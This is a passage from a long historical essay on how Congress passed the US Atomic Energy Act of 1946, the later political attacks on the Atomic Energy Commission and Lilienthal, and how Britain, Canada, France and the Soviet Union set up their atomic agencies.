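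Scientists kept leaving after Truman signed the Act. According to Y-12's *Production work up for grabs*, the physicist John Manley warned Groves on 24 September 1946, almost eight weeks after the signing, that Los Alamos was losing scientists too fast to maintain the position in atomic weapons that the United States had advertised to the world. The laboratory's purpose was also still unsettled. *The Postwar Laboratory* (Meade, 2016) reprints a policy paper that six senior staff members finished on 9 August. They wanted to hand routine bomb production to somebody else and keep only research, but they were still guessing what kind of organisation "the McMahon Bill" would create to take over production.

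Truman probably overstated how many people were leaving because of uncertainty, and a law was a weaker remedy than he implied. His argument could still move Congress because senators could see that the plants were running on expiring wartime funds under a general who had told them he wanted a successor. Congress missed the 1 July deadline by a month and nothing shut down, so the pressure was not absolute, but it would have been hard for senators to drop the subject.

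### Hiroshima as a focusing event

Most people would say Congress acted quickly simply because an atomic bomb had just destroyed a city. The political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of when such events lead to laws in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

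Kingdon separated three processes that run more or less independently. People come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes before anyone is looking for them. Politicians become more or less willing to act as elections and the public mood change. A major law becomes possible when all three come together in what he called a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that this doesn't happen in the order of problem first and solution second. Attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so somebody needs to have one ready. Most windows close before anyone can use them.

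A focusing event can open a policy window. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a reference article, defines such events as "sudden, rare, and harmful", and says they can expose policy failures and mobilise people to correct them. Thomas Birkland has done much of the research, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate afterwards. The results varied with the kinds of people and organisations already active in the field.

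Hiroshima was sudden, rare and immensely harmful, but the harm was to people in Japan, and most Americans didn't see the bombing as a failure of policy. In a *Fortune* poll from November 1945, 54 per cent approved of using the two bombs on cities as the government had done, and another 23 per cent wished it had quickly used many more. TIME reported that in September 1945, 69 per cent had thought developing the bomb was a good idea. The bomb gave the Army and its scientists enormous prestige, unlike an oil spill, which usually embarrasses whoever was responsible for the oil. The May–Johnson bill's sponsors started with the advantage of that prestige.

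The polls also cast doubt on the idea that a frightened public demanded a law. Americans had more immediate worries than the bomb. In October 1945, Gallup's institute asked them to name the country's most important problem for the coming year. Forty-two per cent named jobs, 32 per cent strikes and 19 per cent the return to a peacetime economy. Two per cent named control of the atomic bomb, the same share as food shortages. When pollsters asked about the bomb directly in December, 59 per cent did see a "very real danger" that somebody would use one against the United States within 25 years.

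Americans were no more preoccupied with the bomb the following summer, as Congress finished the bill. Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the Navy's atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Ninety-eight per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, but half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Few of the unworried thought the bomb was harmless. Most of them said that they could do nothing about it or that it was the government's job. A third of respondents could not say, even roughly, what the United Nations was for, although Washington was proposing that it control atomic energy.

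The press had given the public the chance to learn. Drueding's undergraduate thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), describes the scientists' movement as an almost constant presence in magazines and on editorial pages for more than a year after the war. In Eberhart's survey, a large majority had read about the bomb in a newspaper and heard about it on the radio, and almost half had read about it in a magazine, but fewer than four in ten listened to programmes on world affairs. The heavy coverage seems to have made people aware of the bomb without leading most of them to follow the debate over who should control it.

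Pollsters didn't ask the public much about that argument either. Jackson's section on the bomb contains fourteen questions, and none is about whether officers or civilians should run the plants. Polls did show that 71 per cent of the public wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb to itself, although 65 per cent expected other countries to develop one anyway. A senator who voted for strict controls on information in 1946 therefore had little to fear from voters.

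The bombing seems to have worked mainly on Congress and on organised groups, as Birkland's research would suggest. It also revealed that a whole industry existed, which an earthquake or an oil spill rarely does. *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts how the White House press office handed reporters a 1,160-word statement at 11 a.m. on 6 August 1945. Until that morning, secrecy had made public debate on a bill impossible. By early September, Truman, Vandenberg and McMahon had all promised or proposed action.

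Congress's interest lasted eleven months, although Kingdon's theory suggests it would have faded as strikes and shortages took over the news. It lasted partly because the scientists kept writing and lobbying, but also because Congress still had to decide who would own two billion dollars' worth of plants, regardless of the headlines.

### Drafts in the drawer and parties without a position

Officials had a plan for controlling atomic energy before Congress took up the issue. According to EBSCO, the OSRD's 1944 proposal called for a twelve-member commission, appointed by the President, to regulate transfers of fissionable material and oversee the construction and operation of all production plants. Royall and Marbury had turned this proposal into a full bill by the summer of 1945, so May and Johnson could introduce theirs 58 days after Hiroshima.

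That head start saved less time than it might appear. Congress abandoned the War Department's bill within weeks, and McMahon's staff needed only until 20 December to write another, partly because nobody disputed the basic scheme of government ownership worked out in the wartime drafts. But those drafts also contained the provisions that set off the autumn's fight, and it is hard to tell whether the early start saved more time than the fight took.

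The parties had not taken sides on atomic energy. Johnson and McMahon, who sponsored the rival bills in the Senate, were both Democrats, and two Republicans, Vandenberg and Millikin, rescued McMahon's bill in the conference. In October 1945 Gallup's institute asked which party would better handle each of eleven problems, from taxes to lasting peace, and atomic energy was not among them. Differences appeared later. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, a reference article, Republicans had always favoured private ownership and began drafting amendments to the Act as early as 1950. If they held that view in 1946, it didn't yet matter much, because no company was in a position to build a power station, so voting for the government's monopoly would not deny anyone a profit that year.

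### The National Science Foundation

Congress took almost five years to act on another proposal from the same summer, Bush's recommendation for a government foundation to pay for scientific research. Magnuson introduced a bill to create one on 19 July 1945, and Truman signed the law that set up the National Science Foundation on 10 May 1950. Many of the same people took part in both debates. Bush campaigned for both a science foundation and the May–Johnson bill. Conant helped write the first atomic proposal and later became the first chairman of the foundation's board. AIP's catalogue of Byron Miller's papers lists files on both laws.

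The two debates also shared some issues. Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, the agency's own short history, lists patents, the sharing of money between regions, the place of the social sciences, the balance of basic and applied research, and control of the agency. Control caused the most trouble. Bush wanted a part-time board, mostly of scientists, to choose the director. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, who had been introducing bills since 1942, wanted an agency that answered to elected politicians. According to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, which summarises work by the historian Jessica Wang, Kilgore's allies thought the President should appoint the director to give the public a say.

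In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to what Bush wanted, and Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that the bill gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, also part-time, which would normally appoint the director. Two part-time boards would thus separate the director from the President. Truman called this a "distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". Critics had objected to the May–Johnson bill on much the same grounds.

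A dispute over accountability stopped both bills. Congress had a replacement for the atomic energy bill within weeks of Truman's change of mind, and it became law eight months later. The other bill's replacement did not become law until nearly three years after the veto.

Having a draft ready does not explain why Congress acted faster on atomic energy than on the science foundation, because the foundation had more drafts and had them earlier. Bipartisan support does not explain it either, since senators from both parties sponsored the 1947 foundation bill and the Senate passed it by 79 votes to 8. Both conditions may still have been necessary, but since both proposals met them, comparing the two cannot show what would have happened without them.

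The need for a successor to the Army explains Congress's speed much better. In his message vetoing the science foundation bill, Truman wrote that government research would "continue to be carried on whether or not this bill became law", and that signing it would bring no immediate gains. Mazuzan's account confirms this. While Congress argued about the foundation, the Navy paid for university research, the Public Health Service paid for medicine and the AEC paid for physics. There was no deteriorating plant to repair and no general asking to be relieved. The delay did considerable harm to the foundation, which received $3.5 million for its first full year, compared with the $33.5 million Bush had proposed for its first budget. But it did little harm to the government, so politicians could hold out for the arrangement they preferred.

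The case of the proposed National Science Foundation is also consistent with the explanation that government ownership let Congress act quickly on atomic energy. The foundation would have given money to existing universities, in states that each wanted a share. Truman pointed out that most of its members would probably work for institutions that could apply for its grants. Established interests were involved on every side of the question, whereas in 1945 the federal government was the atomic industry's only owner and only customer.

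The comparison also doesn't rule out Hiroshima as an explanation, since no single event put a science foundation on the agenda in the same way. Its main weakness is that atomic energy had a government monopoly, plants in need of a new owner, a famous event and an obvious bearing on national defence, while the foundation had none of these to the same degree. Two cases therefore cannot show which of them mattered most. Congress approved the Office of Naval Research in 1946, without any comparable event, for a Navy that was already building ties with the universities. This is slight evidence that Congress can legislate quickly for existing government work without an event like Hiroshima, but the office was far less controversial than the atomic energy commission or the science foundation.

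The quick passage of the Atomic Energy Act may also have helped to delay the law creating the foundation. Once Congress had given atomic research to the AEC, a large part of American physics no longer needed the foundation, and the foundation's supporters lost one of their best arguments for acting quickly.

### Which date to count from

The Act became law 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. That was about two years after the first proposal for a law, in July 1944, and more than seven and a half years after chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938.

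Hiroshima is the fairest starting point for judging how quickly Congress acted, because members could not debate a subject that the government was hiding from them. But counting from that date makes the government as a whole look faster than it was. Officials had a year to think about the law before the public knew there was anything to regulate, and they were already controlling atomic energy under wartime powers. The Act changed who held that control and made it permanent.

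The choice of end date matters less, but it still changes the length of time. Truman did not name the commissioners until late October 1946. They first met on 13 November and received the plants at midnight on 31 December. If that transfer is the end date, establishing civilian control took almost seventeen months.

The gap between the Atomic Energy Act and the science foundation is smaller, but still there, when both are timed from the first proposals. Kilgore introduced his first bill in 1942, so the foundation took about eight years, compared with two for atomic energy. A starting point is harder to choose for technologies that companies develop in the open, because they have no equivalent of the White House's announcement of the bomb. Comparisons with their laws have to start from an invention, a first sale or a first accident, and the Atomic Energy Act was not especially quick when timed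 from the invention.

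## Political attacks on the Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1949

When the AEC took over the plants at midnight on 31 December 1946, the Senate had not yet confirmed the agency's five commissioners. Truman had appointed them in October, while Congress was not in session. The new Congress had a Republican majority, and some members still doubted that civilians should run the atomic programme. The commissioners waited three months to learn whether they would keep their jobs, then spent much of the next two years defending their decisions.

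David Lilienthal, the chairman, was a lawyer who had helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority since 1933. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had led a division at Los Alamos during the war, was the only scientist. The other commissioners were Lewis Strauss, an investment banker; Sumner Pike, a New England businessman; and William Waymack, a newspaper editor from Iowa. Carroll Wilson, the general manager, was 36 and had worked for Bush during the war.

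### What the Army handed over

The AEC inherited plants, laboratories and offices in thirteen states, many in poor condition. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) write in *Atomic Shield*, the second volume of the agency's official history, that the programme would have collapsed in January 1947 without the Army officers who still ran its local offices.

Hanford was the most urgent problem. Long use had made the graphite in its three reactors swell, which bent the tubes holding the uranium. The Army had shut down the oldest reactor early in 1946 and was running the other two at reduced power to make them last. Hanford's chemical plants recovered the plutonium from the used fuel but sent the uranium into waste tanks, although the AEC was short of ore. The gaseous-diffusion plants at Oak Ridge ran very well, but the only bomb that used their uranium-235 was the wasteful Hiroshima type.

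Bacher went to Los Alamos around the turn of the year to inspect the bombs. Until then, only Groves and a very few of his staff had known how many there were. In February the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's scientific advisers, asked for the number. Lilienthal let Bacher give it only aloud, to within 20 per cent, and with military representatives in the room, and the committee members closed their notebooks before Bacher spoke.

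On 3 April the commissioners took a short written report to Truman. It described the supply of bombs as "very small" and left a blank for the number, which Lilienthal gave aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had put them together had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Truman was visibly shocked. An official history in ICAAD's archive, citing the historian David Rosenberg, concludes that there were probably enough parts for seven bombs. That is more than the "exactly two" that McMahon later claimed, but far fewer than most people in Washington would have guessed.

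The AEC also could not make many more bombs immediately. According to another document in the ICAAD archive, in mid-1947 Los Alamos was still making the bombs for the stockpile in its own laboratories, in very small numbers, and each major component came from a single source.

### The fight over Lilienthal

On 27 January 1947, the Senate members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened hearings on the nominations, with Hickenlooper as chair. The hearings took place on 24 days, according to the catalogue entry for the committee's *Confirmation of Atomic energy commission and general manager* (1947).

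Vandenberg and Millikin began with the role of the armed services, a question they had seemingly settled the year before. Vandenberg said he would not accept "a single closed door" between the AEC and either the Military Liaison Committee or Congress. He softened this the next day, explaining that the officers did not need to attend every meeting. Lilienthal disliked the suggestion that atomic secrets had been safer with the Army. He told the senators that there had been "serious authorized breaches of security", and when McMahon pressed him, he admitted that he meant the Smyth Report. Conant, who had overseen the report, was angry. Lilienthal had defended civilian control by attacking the Army for being too open, which was a bad sign for scientists who hoped a civilian agency would release more information.

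Most of the hearings concerned Lilienthal's past. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee had tried to get TVA jobs for his political allies a decade earlier, and Lilienthal had stopped him. McKellar was not on the committee, but Hickenlooper let him ask questions. McKellar set out to prove that Lilienthal had protected a Communist cell at TVA, a charge that the House committee on un-American activities had already rejected. He also asked where Lilienthal's parents were born. Lilienthal named a town that had belonged to Austria-Hungary and was now in Czechoslovakia, and McKellar suggested that Russia dominated it. The Nuclear Museum quotes *The New York Times* on the insinuation that, with this background, Lilienthal "must be tainted with Communism". Strauss and Lilienthal, who were both Jewish, saw antisemitism in such questions.

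On 4 February McKellar asked Lilienthal whether his sympathies were "very leftist". Lilienthal answered with an unprepared speech on democracy. He said democracy rested on the integrity of the individual and on civil liberties, and required disgust at anyone who would rob a person of "his good name, by imputing things to him, by innuendo, or by insinuation". He thought such attacks could tear the country apart. Several senators congratulated him, and the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* put the speech on their front pages the next morning.

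The speech did not win over the Republican leaders. On 21 February Robert Taft of Ohio, who led the party's policy committee in the Senate and hoped to run for President, called Lilienthal "too 'soft' on issues connected with communism and Soviet Russia". Taft accused him of running TVA arbitrarily and in secret. He also objected to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 plan for an international agency to own the most dangerous atomic plants, because he thought the plan would have given the Soviet Union the bomb.

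Vandenberg, another possible candidate for President, supported Lilienthal. He wrote to a friend that McKellar's charges were "a fantastic fabrication". Because Congress had already made atomic energy a government monopoly, he considered Lilienthal's belief in public ownership an asset in the chairman for the time being. He also feared that rejecting Lilienthal would drive scientists out of the programme. Others supported Lilienthal for his management experience. TIME quoted Senator Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., who had concluded that nobody else in the country had run a project of nearly the same size and complexity.

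On 10 March the committee approved Lilienthal by eight votes to one, with only John Bricker of Ohio against. Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, voted for him. That morning the commissioners met in secret to discuss a file on Oppenheimer, who chaired their General Advisory Committee. The FBI had just reported that his brother had been a Communist and that his wife had a radical background. Bush and Conant assured Lilienthal that Groves had known all this when he chose Oppenheimer in 1942, but the report could have defeated the nomination if the senators had learned of it.

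The full Senate began its debate on 24 March. Homer Ferguson, a Michigan Republican, made a more serious case than McKellar had. He objected to what he saw as the belief in Lilienthal's books that experts had to manage modern society, but he did not call Lilienthal a Communist. He argued that government by experts would start out benevolent and end as tyranny. The scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had also feared experts whom nobody could check. The argument had less force against Lilienthal, because the 1946 Act had made his commission subject to oversight by the President, Congress and the courts.

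Bricker then moved to send the nominations back to the committee and have the FBI investigate the whole agency. TIME expected this would probably end Lilienthal's chances. During the debate Homer Capehart suggested returning the programme to the Army. Taft was open to the idea, remarking that civilians had tried to build the Panama Canal and the Army had had to finish it. McMahon was appalled to hear senators reopen an argument that his Act was supposed to have settled.

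An informal count on the night of 2 April showed a slight majority for Bricker's motion. Vandenberg spoke against it the next day, and the Senate defeated it by 52 votes to 38. Hewlett and Duncan give his speech much of the credit. The speech may have persuaded some Republicans, although *The Washington Post* had counted a comfortable majority for Lilienthal a week earlier. The Senate confirmed Lilienthal on 9 April. According to TIME, 20 Republicans voted with Vandenberg, and 23 others followed Taft and the party's other leaders.

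### Three months without a mandate

Hickenlooper exaggerated when he told the Senate that the delay had paralysed the AEC. In January Wilson hired a director of research and headed off a dispute over union contracts at Oak Ridge. By the end of March he had also extended the contract for running Los Alamos and approved double shifts at a plant that made scarce bomb parts.

The commissioners put off decisions that needed political support. They agreed to avoid public speeches. Wilson postponed talks with the national union leaders, and the AEC took no formal step towards a staffing system outside the civil service, although most commissioners wanted one. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, complained that questions of international control were waiting too. Lilienthal did not write to the head of the Military Liaison Committee about a first meeting until March. Truman did not approve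 the 1947 programme for making fissionable material and weapons until 16 April, a week after the confirmation.

Meanwhile the General Advisory Committee filled much of the gap. All its members had worked in the wartime programme, while most of the commissioners were new to the field. In February Oppenheimer at first hoped to give power reactors equal priority with bombs. Fermi thought the international situation put weapons first, and most of the committee reluctantly agreed, without pressure from any general and only weeks after civilians had taken charge. By the end of March the committee's list of priorities began with reviving Los Alamos, followed by a chemical process to save Hanford's uranium and new reactors to make plutonium. Hewlett and Duncan call the committee's opinions "almost overriding" at this stage.

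### Who should hold the bombs

The armed services had accepted the transfer of the plants but not civilian custody of the finished weapons. Groves had joined the Military Liaison Committee early in 1947 and also led the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained military teams to assemble and handle bombs. His former deputy, General Kenneth Nichols, took over the project in 1948. Truman summoned Nichols and Lilienthal in March of that year and told them he would not tolerate more squabbling. Lilienthal came away thinking the President had stressed civilian control, while Nichols thought he had stressed cooperation, which to Nichols meant giving the bombs to the military.

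The argument over custody of the bomb grew urgent as Soviet forces began to obstruct traffic to Berlin that spring, then cut off the city's land routes in June. Officers and scientists put their cases to the commissioners in New Mexico on 26 and 27 May. Nichols argued that any weapon in a war plan had to be under a single military command, and that a bomb became reliable only when the men who would use it had taken it apart, repaired it and reassembled it themselves. Soldiers already guarded and operated the storage sites. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wrote in his diary, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), that a chief reason for military custody was that whoever was responsible for delivering the bomb should have custody of it.

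Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered on technical grounds. That spring the AEC and the services had tested new designs at Eniwetok, in the Pacific. The first explosion equalled 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. Bradbury said the tests had made almost every part of the existing bombs obsolete, so the services would have to send many of them straight back for rebuilding. By inspecting the weapons, his scientists also learned how to improve them.

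The services' inability to inspect the bombs was a good reason to delay a transfer of custody, but not to rule one out. Most of the General Advisory Committee thought that the services could eventually learn to do it, and suggested giving them part of the stockpile. Lilienthal therefore relied more on the principle that custody was a matter of civilian government, which only the President could settle. He also told Forrestal that an order from the President would reach the storage base in New Mexico within thirty minutes, so civilian custody need not slow the military in an emergency. He conceded that the AEC could not keep custody of bombs stationed in England.

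The two sides met Truman on 21 July. Donald Carpenter, the civilian who now headed the Military Liaison Committee, read a long memorandum aloud while the President shifted in his chair. Kenneth Royall, who had drafted the original War Department bill in 1945, attended as Secretary of the Army. According to Lilienthal's journal, also in the National Security Archive (1948), Royall complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy had gone on weapons. Lilienthal spoke informally and concentrated on civilian control. He had reason for confidence, since the President's aide Clark Clifford had told him three weeks earlier that Truman meant to keep custody in civilian hands.

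Truman announced on 24 July that civilians should keep control of the whole programme, including possession of the bombs (Truman Library, 1948). Forrestal had learned of the decision at a Cabinet meeting the day before, when Truman also said they could reconsider the question after the November election.

Civilian custody kept the services from using a bomb before the President released it, which had some value during a crisis when some officers wanted immediate access. It did not settle when he would release one. A week after the meeting, Forrestal complained that he had to plan without knowing whether the United States would use the bomb at all, and proposed preparing two studies, one assuming that it would and one assuming that it would not. An essay in CrimeReads suggests that Truman avoided the question because he did not want anyone to use the bomb again. That wish would also explain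 why he preferred to leave the weapons with an agency that had no plans to use them.

### The charge of "incredible mismanagement"

The Democrats won back Congress in November 1948, and McMahon replaced Hickenlooper as chairman of the Joint Committee, but criticism of the AEC continued. When the AEC published an unclassified report on its work in January 1949, Senator Millard Tydings objected to a photograph of a model particle accelerator and to the disclosure that a tower at Brookhaven, the new laboratory on Long Island, was the island's tallest structure. McMahon wondered whether the public should know how many bombs the country had, but Truman ruled out releasing the number.

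The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, which reprints later chapters of Hewlett and Duncan's history, describes two embarrassments that then came to light together. One involved science fellowships that the AEC funded, for which the National Research Council chose the students. In April Senator Clyde Hoey of North Carolina asked about a fellow at his state's university who openly called himself a Communist. Lilienthal replied that the student did no secret work, and that testing students' loyalty would let the government interfere in education. Smyth, whom Truman had just nominated as a commissioner, worried about punishing young people for having inquiring minds. Hickenlooper thought private foundations could educate anyone they liked, but the government should not spend public money training people it could not employ.

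On 18 May the *New York Daily News* reported that uranium had vanished from the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Staff there had found on 7 February that a bottle holding about 289 grams, far too little for a bomb, was missing from a vault. They thought somebody had mislaid it or emptied it into a container with other uranium. They took a week to tell the local security officer, and the Chicago office did not ask the FBI to investigate until 28 March. McMahon did not hear until 27 April. By the time the story appeared, chemists had recovered all but a little over four grams of the uranium, though not the bottle.

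Hickenlooper demanded Lilienthal's resignation on 22 May and accused him of "incredible mismanagement". Lilienthal asked the Joint Committee to investigate, and hearings ran from 26 May to 25 August. Hickenlooper listed senior staff who had left and complained that the AEC had let people see secret information before the FBI had finished their background checks. The Levin Chronicle's *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A* (1949), a New Zealand news report, quoted him calling these emergency clearances "brazen effrontery". He also pointed to a building at Hanford for shaping plutonium, whose cost had grown from nearly $9 million to more than $20 million before headquarters understood what was happening.

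Another complaint was that the AEC had sent radioactive isotopes to scientists abroad, including some in Norway. Strauss had opposed these exports inside the commission, so Hickenlooper could cite one of Lilienthal's own colleagues. But the isotopes were byproduct material, which the Act controlled much more loosely than the material for bombs. The Departments of State and Defense and the Military Liaison Committee had not objected.

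After a week of hearings, TIME wrote that Hickenlooper had begun to look more like the defendant than the prosecutor. But Lilienthal admitted to a Senate subcommittee that the AEC had waited far too long to call the FBI about the uranium.

### The Soviet test and the two reports

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August, four days after the last hearing. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris east of Kamchatka on 3 September, and by 19 September a panel that included Bush, Oppenheimer and Bacher was satisfied that the debris came from a bomb. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

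By the time the committee finished its reports, the secret that Hickenlooper wanted to protect had already lost much of its value. The majority report, catalogued as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation into Atomic Energy Commission* (1949), ran to 87 pages. According to TIME, all ten Democrats supported it and six Republicans voted against it. The majority praised the growing stockpile and the tests at Eniwetok. They agreed that the AEC had taken too long to notice the overrun at Hanford, and blamed this partly on a new kind of partnership between government and industry. They found no breach of the Act in the isotope exports and, after reviewing individual cases, no reason to condemn the security system.

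The minority views that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy issued on 26 October filled only four pages. Hickenlooper and his allies wrote that the AEC should have made more progress on weapons, and that it had been indecisive, lax on security and poorly managed. They relied partly on secret evidence, so readers could not check the charge about weapons. Oppenheimer had told the committee in April that progress on weapons was greater than his advisers had thought possible. He had helped to shape the programme he was judging, but the test results support him.

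Hickenlooper's criticisms of the AEC's management were stronger. The agency's accounting had failed to catch a building that cost twice the estimate, and its staff had been slow to report missing bomb material. Lilienthal privately admitted that the Hanford estimates were badly bungled and that the agency compared poorly with TVA. Neither failure was evidence of disloyalty or gave another country a secret. The spies who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union had worked inside the Army's wartime project, under Groves's rules. The dispute over fellowships was a real disagreement about public money, and even Vandenberg, who had saved Lilienthal in 1947, thought Lilienthal's position was weak.

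The Soviet test shifted the argument from whether the AEC was careful enough to whether it was making enough bombs. McMahon, who had fought to keep generals off the commission, now argued that the country could never have too many bombs. In late September Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that one extension to the Oak Ridge plants might cost as much as $350 million. The plans were older than the test, but the test gave Congress a strong reason to pay for them.

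### What the attacks changed

The attacks affected how the AEC worked more than who controlled the programme. Congress did not return it to the Army, and Truman did not give the services the bombs. But Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who ran the appropriations subcommittee that funded the AEC, decided to write conditions on fellowships into law. According to TIME, Lilienthal had promised to change the scheme himself. To prevent mismanagement, Congress also barred the AEC from starting construction without an accurate estimate of the full cost. The director of production said that contractors would now have to wait until 80 per cent of the drawings were ready, instead of 15 per cent. He expected this to cause a delay of at least five months to the plant for recovering Hanford's uranium, one of the projects the scientific advisers thought most urgent.

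Some of the damage was harder to measure. One scientist at Oak Ridge asked to stop working on plutonium recovery because he feared for his reputation if any went missing. Hewlett and Duncan describe the AEC after the hearings as "confused and cautious". They were the agency's own historians and drew on Lilienthal's journal, which helps explain their sympathy for him, but the changes in the AEC's leadership support their description to some extent. Waymack had resigned in December 1948, and Bacher left a few months later. Smyth and Gordon Dean, a former law partner of McMahon's, replaced them.

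Lilienthal decided to resign in the autumn of 1949 and left early in 1950. The hearings had exhausted him, and the secret debate then under way over the hydrogen bomb probably also influenced his decision. Pike became acting chairman. He was the last member of Lilienthal's original commission, and TIME reported that Hickenlooper was threatening to hold up his reappointment. The Senate confirmed Pike on 10 July 1950 by 55 votes to 24, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 367* (1950).

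## Atomic institutions in Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union

The Soviet and French governments both set up atomic agencies within three months of Hiroshima, well before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. Canada and Britain passed their own laws soon afterward.

| Country | Founding act | Days since Hiroshima | Who held power | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Decree, 20 August 1945 | 14 | Lavrenty Beria's Special Committee, under Stalin | None |
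| France | Ordinance, 18 October 1945 (30 October in the official gazette) | 73 (or 85) | A committee chaired by the head of government | None |
| United States | Statute, 1 August 1946 | 360 | Five civilian commissioners | Almost ten months of bills, hearings and amendments |
| Canada | Statute, 31 August 1946 | 390 | A five-member board | Debated, with support from all parties |
| Britain | Statute, 6 November 1946 | 457 | The Minister of Supply | Debated, with no challenge to state control |

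### The Soviet decree

The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, created a nine-member Special Committee to supervise all atomic work, including building a bomb. Beria, who ran the secret police, chaired it. The other members included party leaders, industrial managers and two physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Under the Special Committee, a new First Chief Directorate would run the laboratories and factories. Boris Vannikov left his post as munitions minister to lead the directorate.

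Stalin gave the committee ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the directorate should take over. He also put Beria in charge of spying abroad for information about the bomb. Nobody outside the programme could interfere with the directorate or ask about its work without permission from Stalin's cabinet. Stalin alone signed the decree, and a Russian military history journal published it in 1995.

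None of the nine members represented the Army or Navy, but the programme still answered only to Stalin. Kapitsa wrote to him that autumn to complain about Beria's leadership, and had left the committee by the end of the year. Unlike the American scientists who opposed the May–Johnson bill, he could not appeal to newspapers or legislators.

### The French ordinance

General Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the French atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). According to CEA's eightieth-anniversary text, *Pionniers d'hier, précurseurs de demain* (2025), de Gaulle received the draft ordinance on 14 October 1945 and the government approved it four days later. *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique (30 octobre 1945)* (1945), published in the Journal officiel de la République française, also gives the date as 18 October.

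De Gaulle, as head of the government, chaired the CEA's governing committee. A scientist, titled high commissioner, directed the technical work, while an administrator-general controlled the money. The CEA could keep its accounts like a private business and was exempt from the usual financial inspections. The drafters acknowledged that this was unusual and wrote that nobody could cite it as a precedent.

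*Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) seems mistaken in saying that the National Assembly approved the CEA's creation. The ordinance mentions only the government and its legal advisers, and France had no elected parliament until voters chose one on 21 October, three days after the government approved the CEA. *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (Coutrot, 1981) describes a few scientists and engineers who planned the agency in strict secrecy, wrote its law and then ran it. Coutrot contrasts their speed with the slow compromises of ordinary democratic government. Later governments of different parties kept the agency.

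Historians disagree about whether France wanted a bomb from the start. Coutrot sees the CEA as evidence that de Gaulle was determined to regain France's position by having a bomb. Hecht writes that a bomb seemed technically and politically out of the question in the early years. The ordinance listed national defence alongside science and industry as fields for research, so it left the choice open.

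The CEA's first high commissioner, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, opposed nuclear weapons. His wife Irène, with whom he had shared a Nobel Prize, also joined the CEA's committee. He had secretly become a Communist in 1942, when the party was a leading force in the Resistance. Under him, the CEA started France's first reactor, Zoé, on 15 December 1948. *France's Oppenheimer* (Physics Today, 2025) recounts how American magazines and newspapers soon attacked it as a Communist's reactor.

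On 5 April 1950 Joliot-Curie told a Communist Party congress that Communist scientists would never use their knowledge to help a war against the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Georges Bidault, who needed no hearings to remove him, dismissed him on 28 April. TIME quoted Bidault as saying that Joliot-Curie's statements and his "unreserved acceptance" of party resolutions made it impossible to keep him. Irène lost her post a few months later, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The End of the Curie Hold on French Science* (2000).

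After Joliot-Curie left, officials at the CEA moved towards a bomb before their government had decided to build one. In 1951 the governing committee chose graphite reactors, which ran on natural uranium and could make plutonium for weapons, and aimed to produce 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years. Hecht found that almost everyone on the committee had the military use in mind, although no prime minister had seriously considered a bomb. Parliament funded the plan in July 1952 after very little debate. An engineer who worked on the early designs told Hecht that some committee members also favoured graphite because many of the people with experience of heavy-water reactors were Communists, and changing the technology made it easier to leave them out.

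### The Canadian statute

Canadian officials began work on a law on 20 September 1945, almost a year before the law received royal assent, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Regulation*. Clarence Howe, the minister of reconstruction, proposed a five-member civilian board to conduct research and supervise the country's uranium plants. TIME reported that he avoided the American argument over civilian or military control by promising that Canada would do research only for civilian uses. All parties supported the bill.

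The board's first president was Andrew McNaughton, a general who had commanded Canadian forces in England during the war and had earlier led the National Research Council. Appointing a general would have caused trouble in Washington, but it mattered less in Canada because the programme was small, with a proposed research budget of $3.5 million a year, and was not making bombs. The board could still make rules to keep atomic information secret.

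Canada could have tried to build weapons. Time reported that Howe told the House of Commons that Canada's ordnance experts could produce a bomb with the explosive material the country made, though he doubted they would. But Canada was already a partner of two countries that took responsibility for the military side, so its restraint cannot be credited to the board or the statute alone.

### The British statute and the secret decision

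Britain began building its atomic organisation before it had an atomic energy law. In October 1945 Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the Commons that the government would set up a research establishment, which it placed at Harwell, a former airfield near Oxford. Members debated the Atomic Energy Bill a year later. Hansard's *Atomic Energy Bill*, the official record, shows that late in the main debate, on 8 October 1946, an MP named Palmer remarked that nobody in the House had challenged the principle of state control.

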